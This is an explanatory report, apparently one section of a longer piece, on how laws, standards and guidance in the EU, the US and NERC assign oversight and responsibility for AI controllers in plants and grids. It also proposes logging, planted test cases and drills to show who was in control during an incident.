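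The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". One example is a system that monitors water pressure. But the owner of an AI controller that runs the pumps could argue that the controller isn't covered, because the waterworks can't function without it. The definition supports covering the controller if its failure would endanger people, and the definition should carry more weight than the preamble.

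A system that only gives advice can count too, because a safety component doesn't have to operate equipment. But the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare information for a human assessment. Montana's exclusions closely resemble these.

Most chemical plants are outside the infrastructure list because they make products such as plastics or rubber rather than supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Their AI could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that need an outside body's approval. An AI controller that only saves steam on a distillation column may fall outside the high-risk rules.

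#### What the maker and the owner must do

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the maker, to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the AI can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
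- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the AI at all
- stop it in a safe state

The last requirement is harder to meet in a plant than it may seem. A stop button doesn't produce a safe state if it leaves two valves frozen in a bad position, so the designer has to decide what takes over when an operator presses it.

Article 26 covers the deployer, normally the owner. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the AI, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, report serious incidents, and tell workers before introducing it. An owner that develops its own AI controller can have the provider's duties as well.

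These articles require much of what an operator needs for real control, including knowledge, skill and authority, but they don't specify how much time the operator must have. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because even motivated people can't keep watching a screen for long when little is happening. The owner will have to decide what staffing, displays and practice make oversight "effective".

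Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). These fines do not apply to the human operator personally.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an owner who installs a controller in 2027 could avoid the duties for years.

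### Who may run the North American grid

After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress required compliance with reliability standards, as the investigators had recommended. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. NERC, the industry's reliability body, writes them and federal regulators approve them. The maximum fine is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

These standards apply to companies according to their role in the grid, so nobody has to decide whether AI is in control. A company that lets its lines overload has broken the rules whether the mistake came from a person, a formula or a neural network. Some standards address what went wrong in 2003. For example, companies must have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed.

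Only certified system operators may fill the real-time positions that run the transmission network and balance supply with demand. Uncertified staff can do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for its performance. The companies that employ these operators must act to keep the grid reliable, if necessary by instructing others to change their output or cut off customers. Those instructed must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. Companies must also give their system operators authority to approve planned outages of the tools used to monitor the grid.

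The certification rule doesn't cover the people who run individual power stations, wind farms or battery farms. An owner could therefore put an AI controller in charge of a battery farm without replacing anyone who needs a certificate. The utility's certified operators would still have to deal with the effects on the grid.

NERC has not created a separate standard for AI. Its nonbinding 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI mainly as support for system operators. In *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, Schlottmann advises power companies to examine AI under the rules they already follow for other tools, and to be able to show auditors who owns the tool, who can change it and how people review its output. Schlottmann works for a company that sells compliance services, but this is a reasonable reading of rules that don't mention AI.

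Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity industry and doubted that regulation would keep up. Smaller utilities face lighter rules, so they can adopt new technology faster, but they often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change a product. The utilities with the least supervision may therefore also have the least influence over how their AI works. Stewart and colleagues suggest matching safeguards to the possible harm. AI that writes customers' energy reports could run with little supervision, while AI that disconnects equipment to protect the grid may need a conventional fallback and manual control.

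### Could an AI agent have an operator's access?

NERC's security standards, known as CIP, control who can access the computers that run the grid. One of them, CIP-004, requires people to pass a background check and complete training before they get access. Some grid security specialists have discussed changing the standards so that an AI agent could have access too.

Tom Alrich, a blogger on these standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that AI agents should never control systems that operate or monitor the main grid. Alrich says nobody can examine a large language model well enough to know beforehand that it won't invent an emergency and disconnect a line. If it did, the supplier could block that particular mistake but couldn't be sure that a slightly different version would never occur.

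Alrich asks for "100% certainty", which no one can provide for people or conventional software either. In 2003, for example, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled and its operators dismissed telephone warnings. It would be fairer to compare the agent's mistakes with those of the people and software it would replace, and to consider what other equipment would limit the harm. Alrich's argument is also about language models. Engineers can test a learned controller that only adjusts voltages within fixed limits much more thoroughly than an agent that can type any command.

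The argument about fixing mistakes is stronger. If an operator makes a dangerous error, the company can ask why, retrain the person or withdraw their access. There is no obvious equivalent of a background check for software that its supplier can replace overnight. An agent also can't hold a system operator's certificate, so a certified person would presumably still be ultimately responsible for what it did. If the agent acted within seconds, that person would be responsible for actions they couldn't control.

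Alrich doesn't object to operators taking advice from a language model. The CIP standards cover systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and Alrich reasons that advice doesn't take effect that quickly. But that depends on how operators use it. If they rely on a program during an emergency and act on its recommendations within two minutes, the effect could come well within the limit. Such a program could count as a substantial factor in a decision under Montana's wording, yet fall outside the CIP standards on Alrich's reading.

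### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The joint guidance that CISA published in December 2025 advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, but does not prohibit it. Where AI does change the control logic, the agencies recommend points at which people step in, such as when the process crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

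Under the guidance, owners should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, and should set thresholds for doing so. Staff should practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear. Before buying AI, owners should consider whether an established technology would do the job.

Some of the advice concerns suppliers. Contracts should require them to explain which AI features a product contains and to let the owner switch features off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. In the earlier example of the false overflow alarm, the vendor gave such a warning, but the manager ignored it. Requiring disclosure works only if someone at the plant is responsible for acting on the warning and has the authority to do so.

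"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, but they don't specify which humans. Instead, they ask owners to define the duties of everyone involved, including vendors, to avoid confusion after an incident. This guidance is voluntary, so no regulator can fine an owner merely for rejecting it. It could still matter in a negligence claim, because a court may ask why an owner ignored widely available advice.

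### Keeping the shutdown system separate

Process-safety rules regulate the hazard rather than the AI. In the United States, employers with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse the hazards, train operators, and write procedures that include emergency shutdown. They must also review changes to the process before making them. Installing an AI controller would normally require such a review. Retraining one probably should too, because it can change how the plant behaves even if the equipment stays the same. The maximum fine is about $165,000 for each wilful or repeated violation.

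IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that its failures can't compromise the shutdown system. An AI controller that sets valves normally belongs to the ordinary system, so the owner can let it run the process without relying on it for emergency shutdown.

Separating the control system from the shutdown system makes it less likely that both fail together. Under the standard, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If it fails at that rate, and the shutdown system independently fails to respond once in every 100 times it is needed, both fail together about once in 1,100 years.

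If the AI controller and the shutdown system rely on the same level sensor, one stuck sensor can both mislead the controller and disable the shutdown system. The figure of 1,100 years then no longer holds, and the shutdown system gives no protection against such faults. Honeywell's software can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, so engineers would have to ensure that the shutdown system never depended on that value.

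Separation also doesn't make the AI reliable. Once in 11 years is the lowest rate of dangerous failure that engineers may claim for a control system, and a poorly tested learned controller could do much worse. If it created a dangerous situation every year, the same independent shutdown system would fail to stop one about every 100 years. An owner can't tell which rate applies without counting how often the AI pushes the process towards a shutdown.

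Standards bodies are more wary of putting AI inside the safety system. IEC 61508, the general standard that IEC 61511 builds on, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software, except at the lowest of its four safety levels.

### Reactors and licensed operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included a scale of AI autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI offers insights that don't affect the plant's safety or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which people check and carry out. At level 3, the AI makes decisions and acts under human oversight, and at level 4 it acts without human involvement.

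The NRC's boundary between levels 1 and 2 depends on what the AI's advice could affect, a distinction the Montana law doesn't clearly make. A program that schedules office cleaning and one that recommends a change in cooling both only give advice, but the second could affect the reactor. The NRC calls the levels notional and uses them to plan for closer scrutiny as autonomy increases. Reaching a level doesn't give an owner permission to use the AI.

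The binding rules concern people and equipment. US regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to handle controls that directly change a nuclear reactor's power. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the power needs the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. An AI controller that adjusted the water supply might need this consent too. Conventional automatic systems already act without a person approving each action, so the regulator would have to decide whether an operator could consent in advance to all the decisions an AI makes during a shift. As in process plants, the design must also keep the protection system separate enough from the control system to work when the control system fails.

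Nuclear operators have more at stake personally under these rules than most control-room staff, because the NRC licenses them individually. It can suspend an operator's licence or take other action against the operator, as well as penalising the company.

### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Role of people | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | The deployer | "Critical" AI controls a facility in whole or in part | None specified | None in the act |
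| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for infrastructure) | The provider and the deployer | AI is intended as a safety component | Understand, monitor, override and stop it | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| North American grid | Registered companies | The company's role in the grid | Certified operators fill the main real-time positions | In the US, more than $1.5 million per violation per day |
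| CISA guidance | Owners, voluntarily | Learned software in operational technology | Stay in the loop, especially when AI acts directly | None |
| US process safety | The employer | Dangerous chemicals above a set quantity | Follow procedures and shut down in an emergency | About $165,000 per wilful or repeated violation |
| US nuclear | The plant's licence holder and individual operators | Operating a reactor | Licensed operators handle or consent to changes in power | Fines, orders or loss of a licence |

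The rules in the last two rows come closest to testing whether a person could intervene. When a nuclear plant relies on an operator as a backup for a failed digital protection system, NRC guidance calls for an analysis showing that the time available exceeds the time the operator needs. The plant then tests the result with crews, usually on a simulator. Process engineers make a similar comparison before they count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection.

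The laws written for AI require no such measurement. An owner in Montana could comply with a policy that names the operator as the safeguard, even if damage becomes unavoidable before the operator can act. Once the EU Act's duties apply, a regulator could challenge the same arrangement because oversight that always comes too late isn't effective.

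## How can control be recorded so that responsibility can be assigned?

After an accident, an inquiry has to compare what each person was supposed to do with what they could have done. The owner can write down duties beforehand and measure response times, but only a record made during the event can show who or what was in control and what the operator could see.

### Modelling who does what

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York designed a type of diagram for setting out duties before anything goes wrong. It contains actors (people, organisations or AI systems), occurrences (decisions, actions or omissions) and resources, which one actor produces and another uses. An asterisk marks an occurrence that belongs to an AI. Labelled arrows show who has which kind of responsibility, who uses what, who is subordinate to whom and who acts in place of whom.

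For a control room, the diagram might show an alarm program that watches a level, the alarm it produces, and an operator who uses the alarm to decide when to close a drain. It would also include the vendor that trained the program and the engineer who approves updates. A team then goes through the diagram with a list of guidewords, a technique chemical engineers already use to look for hazards. The examples below apply the York group's guidewords to a plant.

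| Guideword | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | The vendor tested the controller only in summer |
| Misassigned | The operator has to approve software that they can't evaluate |
| Overloaded | One operator watches two units |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The operator and the AI controller both adjust the feed |
| Missing | Nobody has to check a sensor after maintenance |
| Early, late or out of order | The alarm sounds too late for anyone to respond |
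| Incorrect | An engineer enters the wrong limit |

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a program they were developing to predict complications in diabetes patients. They found that nobody had the task of checking the software tools used to build it. But many of their remedies for other problems depended on the doctor to discuss predictions with the patient, study the program's explanations and use clinical expertise. Together, these extra tasks could overload the doctor. A plant's design team could make the same mistake by relying on the operator to check for every problem. The diagram at least shows this, because too many arrows lead to one person.

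So far, the evidence for the method comes mainly from these worked examples and expert review. Nobody has shown that it prevents accidents or makes inquiries fairer.

### The diagram of the Tempe crash

The York group also modelled the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. They listed eight findings from the investigation and judged that seven described causes of the crash. One was the safety driver's inattention, and four were failings by Uber.

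Only the driver's inattention led to a conviction. In their table, Ryan and colleagues mark Uber's liability as "not tested" for all four of the company's failings. They call Uber's settlement with the family a missed opportunity to test how civil liability applies to such systems.

The diagrams also show how one actor's failure affected another's task. The car's task was to warn of a collision, and the driver's was to intervene. The accident diagram marks the warning as "late" and traces the delay to problems with Uber's risk assessment. An earlier warning would have given the driver more time and partly made up for her complacency. Other people's failures therefore increased the risk she carried, although the diagram still shows her as blameworthy for not watching the road.

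Some of the labels are debatable. The group held Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because staff had worked under heavy pressure. A critic could argue that Uber was responsible for the pressure too. The diagram also represents Uber as a single actor, since the public documents didn't name the people who made each decision. An owner who diagrams its own plant can avoid this by assigning every task to a named job.

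### Matching duties with authority and means

A person named as responsible on a diagram may be unable to carry out the duty. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book about AI agents that write software, recommends testing what each accountable person can actually authorise, change, stop or reverse. The test should use that person's own login, because an administrator may be able to do things the person can't. It should also establish what information they have and when it becomes too late to intervene. Jarmak's own approval queue failed such an audit because scripts could bypass it when some components were missing.

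Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this practice is limited, and most of the book concerns software that people can inspect without time pressure. But the test is easy to adapt to a plant, as in these invented examples.

| Duty | Who has it | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI before a column runs dry | Operator | Time | An earlier alarm or an automatic response |
| Keep faulty updates out of the plant | Process engineer | Authority, because the vendor installs updates remotely | A right to refuse them |
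| Allow a wider safety margin when a crew is nearby | Operator | Information, because permits stay in the maintenance office | Permits sent to the control room |
| Call in help during a flood of alarms | Shift supervisor | Authority, because the plant manager must approve overtime | Permission given in advance |

When someone has a duty without the means to fulfil it, the owner can supply the means or move the duty to someone who has them. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) proposes looking for such mismatches by comparing each way of using an AI with each human role. One example is a reviewer who formally approves results but has no authority to modify them. Each mismatch then becomes a requirement for the system's designers.

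Sometimes a failure develops too fast for anyone to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether humans should have final authority over automation depends on the context, because people's abilities are limited. When a failure in a plant develops within seconds, the people who design and approve the automatic protection are responsible for stopping it.

### What the vendor's contract should settle

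For a learned controller, the most important contract term is who approves retraining. One sensible arrangement is to have the vendor retrain the controller and run an agreed set of tests, and the owner's process engineer accept or refuse the new version. The operators should hear about any change before their shift, and the old version should be ready to reinstall. A controller that keeps learning while it runs has no natural point for approval, so the contract has to limit how far it may change before someone reviews it.

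*Physical AI* (2026) points out that replacing a model and raising a machine's permitted speed can affect different parts of the argument that the machine is safe. For a plant, the contract should therefore require approval for changes to the operating envelope and to the sensors the AI uses, as well as to the model.

An owner with the right to refuse updates can cause harm by refusing one that corrects a dangerous fault. In the earlier example of the false overflow alarm, the manager delayed retraining to protect production. A contract could require the owner to install urgent corrections by a deadline or switch the AI off.

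CISA and its partners also advise owners to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor, and to set rules for the vendor's use of plant data. Contracts for cloud services should also cover incident response and audits. If the logs exist only on the vendor's computers, the company whose product is under suspicion holds the main evidence. The owner therefore needs its own copy, in a format that investigators can read without the vendor's help.

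### What the log needs to contain

CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with the time of each, under an identity that can't be confused with a person's or another machine's. If an AI controller acts through an operator's login, the record will attribute its moves to the operator. *Physical AI* adds that a record of a safety event should connect the version of the model with its decisions, the resulting actions, human interventions and the history of updates. A plant would need at least:

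- who or what controlled each valve and setpoint at every moment
- the AI's version, goals and operating envelope, and the readings it received
- what the operator's screens showed, including alarms and which pages were open
- every override, with the action the operator took instead
- every handover, with the times of the request, the acknowledgement and the actual transfer.

When the AI only proposes actions, the log should also include proposals that the operator rejected, changed or left unanswered. Jarmak warns against judging a system from executed actions alone, because that leaves out the cases where people disagreed with it or didn't respond.

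The record of what operators saw on their screens has to be separate from the process data. During the 2003 blackout, most of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting correct readings after the alarms froze. An investigator who had only those readings could have concluded that the operators knew much more than they did. The clocks used to timestamp the records also have to agree, since a one-minute difference can reverse the recorded order of an alarm and an override.

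Without an acknowledged handover, the AI and the operator can each be waiting for the other to act. A safer design keeps the AI in control until the operator accepts the handover, with an automatic fallback if nobody does. Even then, the acknowledgement proves only that someone pressed a button. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing crises, recommends telling operators their current role, for example "you are now acting as gatekeeper", and recording the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. A short note such as "second gauge normal" could later explain why an operator let the AI continue.

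### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, including the state of the autopilot, and another for sound in the cockpit. These recordings may not show what a pilot saw. On Air France Flight 447, the data recorder stored the airspeed displayed on the left but not the one displayed on the right, where the pilot flying the aircraft was sitting. French investigators later recommended cameras that would record the whole instrument panel.

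Ordinary cars have event data recorders, which typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a different recorder for automated cars, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It logs when the automated system was in control, when it signalled for a person to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a serious fault. The DSSAD also saves more detailed data when an event such as a collision occurs.

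In Britain, such a record could show that the company behind the driving system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, was liable for a crash. But participants at a 2022 meeting of UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, agreed that the recorder was primarily for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, and that determining liability was only a possible further use.

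UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth object. UNECE's experts on data recording have also agreed on a proposal to require images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event.

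A fourteen-second recording would be far too short for most chemical plants. At Longford, the trouble began the night before the explosion. A plant should record continuously and preserve perhaps two days of data after any serious event, including a near miss. Four weeks before the explosion, Longford had a similar upset that nobody reported. A recorder that saved data automatically would have preserved the evidence, but someone would still have had to review it.

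### One event, minute by minute

Suppose an AI controller chooses the temperature setpoint of a reactor that normally runs at 120 °C. Its operating envelope is 115 to 125 °C. One night the feed is unusually reactive, so a temperature that is normally safe can start a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the plant can remove it. Only opening an emergency cooling valve outside the control room can then prevent an accident. The response takes six minutes: one for the operator to confirm the temperature on a second thermometer and five for a colleague to reach the valve and open it.

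| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The AI raises the setpoint from 120 to 124 °C | Control log |
| 02:13 | The high-temperature alarm sounds | Alarm log and screen recording |
| 02:14 | The operator confirms the reading, switches off the AI and radios a colleague | Override log and radio recording |
| 02:17 | Emergency cooling can no longer stop the reaction | Simulation after the accident |
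| 02:19 | The colleague opens the valve | Valve log |
| 02:21 | Escaping vapour injures a worker | Site video |

The operator responded to the alarm at once, but the response took six minutes and the alarm left four. Skipping the check would have saved only one minute, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for what happened after the alarm. The inquiry should turn to whoever set the alarm threshold, approved the envelope and put the emergency valve where nobody could reach it quickly.

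But the AI had changed the setpoint three minutes before the alarm. An operator who recognised the danger by 02:11 could have completed the full response in time, and reversing the change alone might have been enough. The inquiry therefore needs to know what was on the screen at 02:10.

If the recording shows that the new setpoint appeared only on a page the operator had no reason to open, the operator had no fair chance to catch the change. If a message instead appeared in the middle of the main screen, and the operator had been told about the reactive feed and trained to reject such changes, the operator probably could have prevented the accident and bears some of the blame. Without the warning about the feed, the change would have looked like an ordinary move within approved limits, even in a prominent message.

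If the screen recording is missing, the inquiry can still conclude that the alarm came too late, because any delay in displaying it would only have given the operator less time. But the inquiry can't determine whether the operator could have caught the change at 02:10. The control log proves that the AI made the change, and people may easily assume in hindsight that the operator saw it. The fair finding is that this part of the operator's responsibility is unknown. Only the owner could have kept the recording, so its absence shouldn't count against the operator.

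The six-minute response time also needs evidence. If the owner timed ordinary night crews' responses before the accident, the inquiry can rely on that figure. If nobody measured it, the owner may argue afterwards that a competent operator would have needed only three minutes.

### Watching for a gradual loss of control

People can gradually lose control of a process without anyone deciding to give it up. Operators override the AI less often, engineers widen its limits, and crews forget how to work without it. An owner can monitor all three changes.

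A falling override rate is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Suppose the AI controllers at two plants each propose 10,000 moves a month for operators to approve, and the operators never reject a good move.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 100 | 20 |
| Bad proposals that operators reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad proposals that reach the process | 80 | 0 |

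Plant B has a better controller and attentive operators, while Plant A's operators miss four bad proposals in five. Both plants have the same override rate, so it doesn't show whether operators are attentive. Approval times don't show this either, because a quick approval may reflect expertise rather than carelessness, as Jarmak also notes.

The owner can tell the two plants apart by adding test cases, say 20 proposals that a competent operator should reject. The software discards these proposals even if the operator approves them. Plant A's operators would reject about 4, and Plant B's would reject all 20. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then telling screeners that the images were tests.

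Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, since operators who catch 18 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The tests must also resemble real faults, or operators may learn to spot the tests. For an AI controller that acts without approval, the owner should run the tests on a simulator, because a false reading on a live system could make the controller act dangerously. Tests on a live system should stop during any real disturbance.

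Widening limits are easier to detect. If engineers let an AI move a valve between 45 and 55 percent open, then between 40 and 60, and later between 30 and 70, each change may seem modest, but together they quadruple the range. Each review should compare the new limits with the original ones, and the log should show who approved each change and on what evidence. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one step at a time, for one type of action, and deciding beforehand what results would justify the next step.

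Drills without the AI show whether people still have the skills to take over. A useful drill measures how long an ordinary crew takes to stabilise the process, so that the owner can compare this with the time available in an emergency. If the response in the reactor example slows from six minutes to eight, the owner has found a problem that the override rate would not show. A drill announced a week ahead and run by the best crew would probably miss this slowdown.

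### The cost of recording everything

Storage is a small part of the cost. A unit with 500 readings, each taking 16 bytes every second, produces about 0.7 gigabytes a day, or 250 gigabytes a year, before compression. Screen recordings need more space, but security and trust are harder problems than storage. Detailed logs would help an attacker understand the plant, so they need their own protection.

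Operators also have good reason to worry about surveillance. A recording made to explain accidents can also show managers which operators took long breaks or responded slowly at 4 am. If managers use it for discipline, operators may hide mistakes, or override the AI's sound decisions to look attentive. Ryan and colleagues favour a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame. *Physical AI* likewise says that recording should serve investigation and safety improvement, not unrestricted surveillance.

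Some limits on monitoring staff do little to hinder an inquiry. The owner can record screens without filming faces, delete routine recordings after a month, and require a staff representative's consent before anyone opens a recording. It can also use the results of planted tests to improve training and displays, and keep them out of individual performance reviews. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, generally has a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff.

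An owner can promise not to punish an operator on the basis of a recording, but it can't stop a court from ordering the recording's release. Aviation has had similar disputes for decades. American law restricts the public release of cockpit sound recordings, but pilots' unions have still opposed cameras in the cockpit.

Recording can also be unfair if it covers only the control room. An owner might have a record of every click an operator made on the night of an accident but none of the meeting where managers cut the shift from two people to one. It would then be easy to prove the operator's lapse but hard to establish who made the staffing decision. Decisions about staffing, alarm thresholds, retraining and operating limits need to be recorded with dates, names and reasons, just as overrides are.
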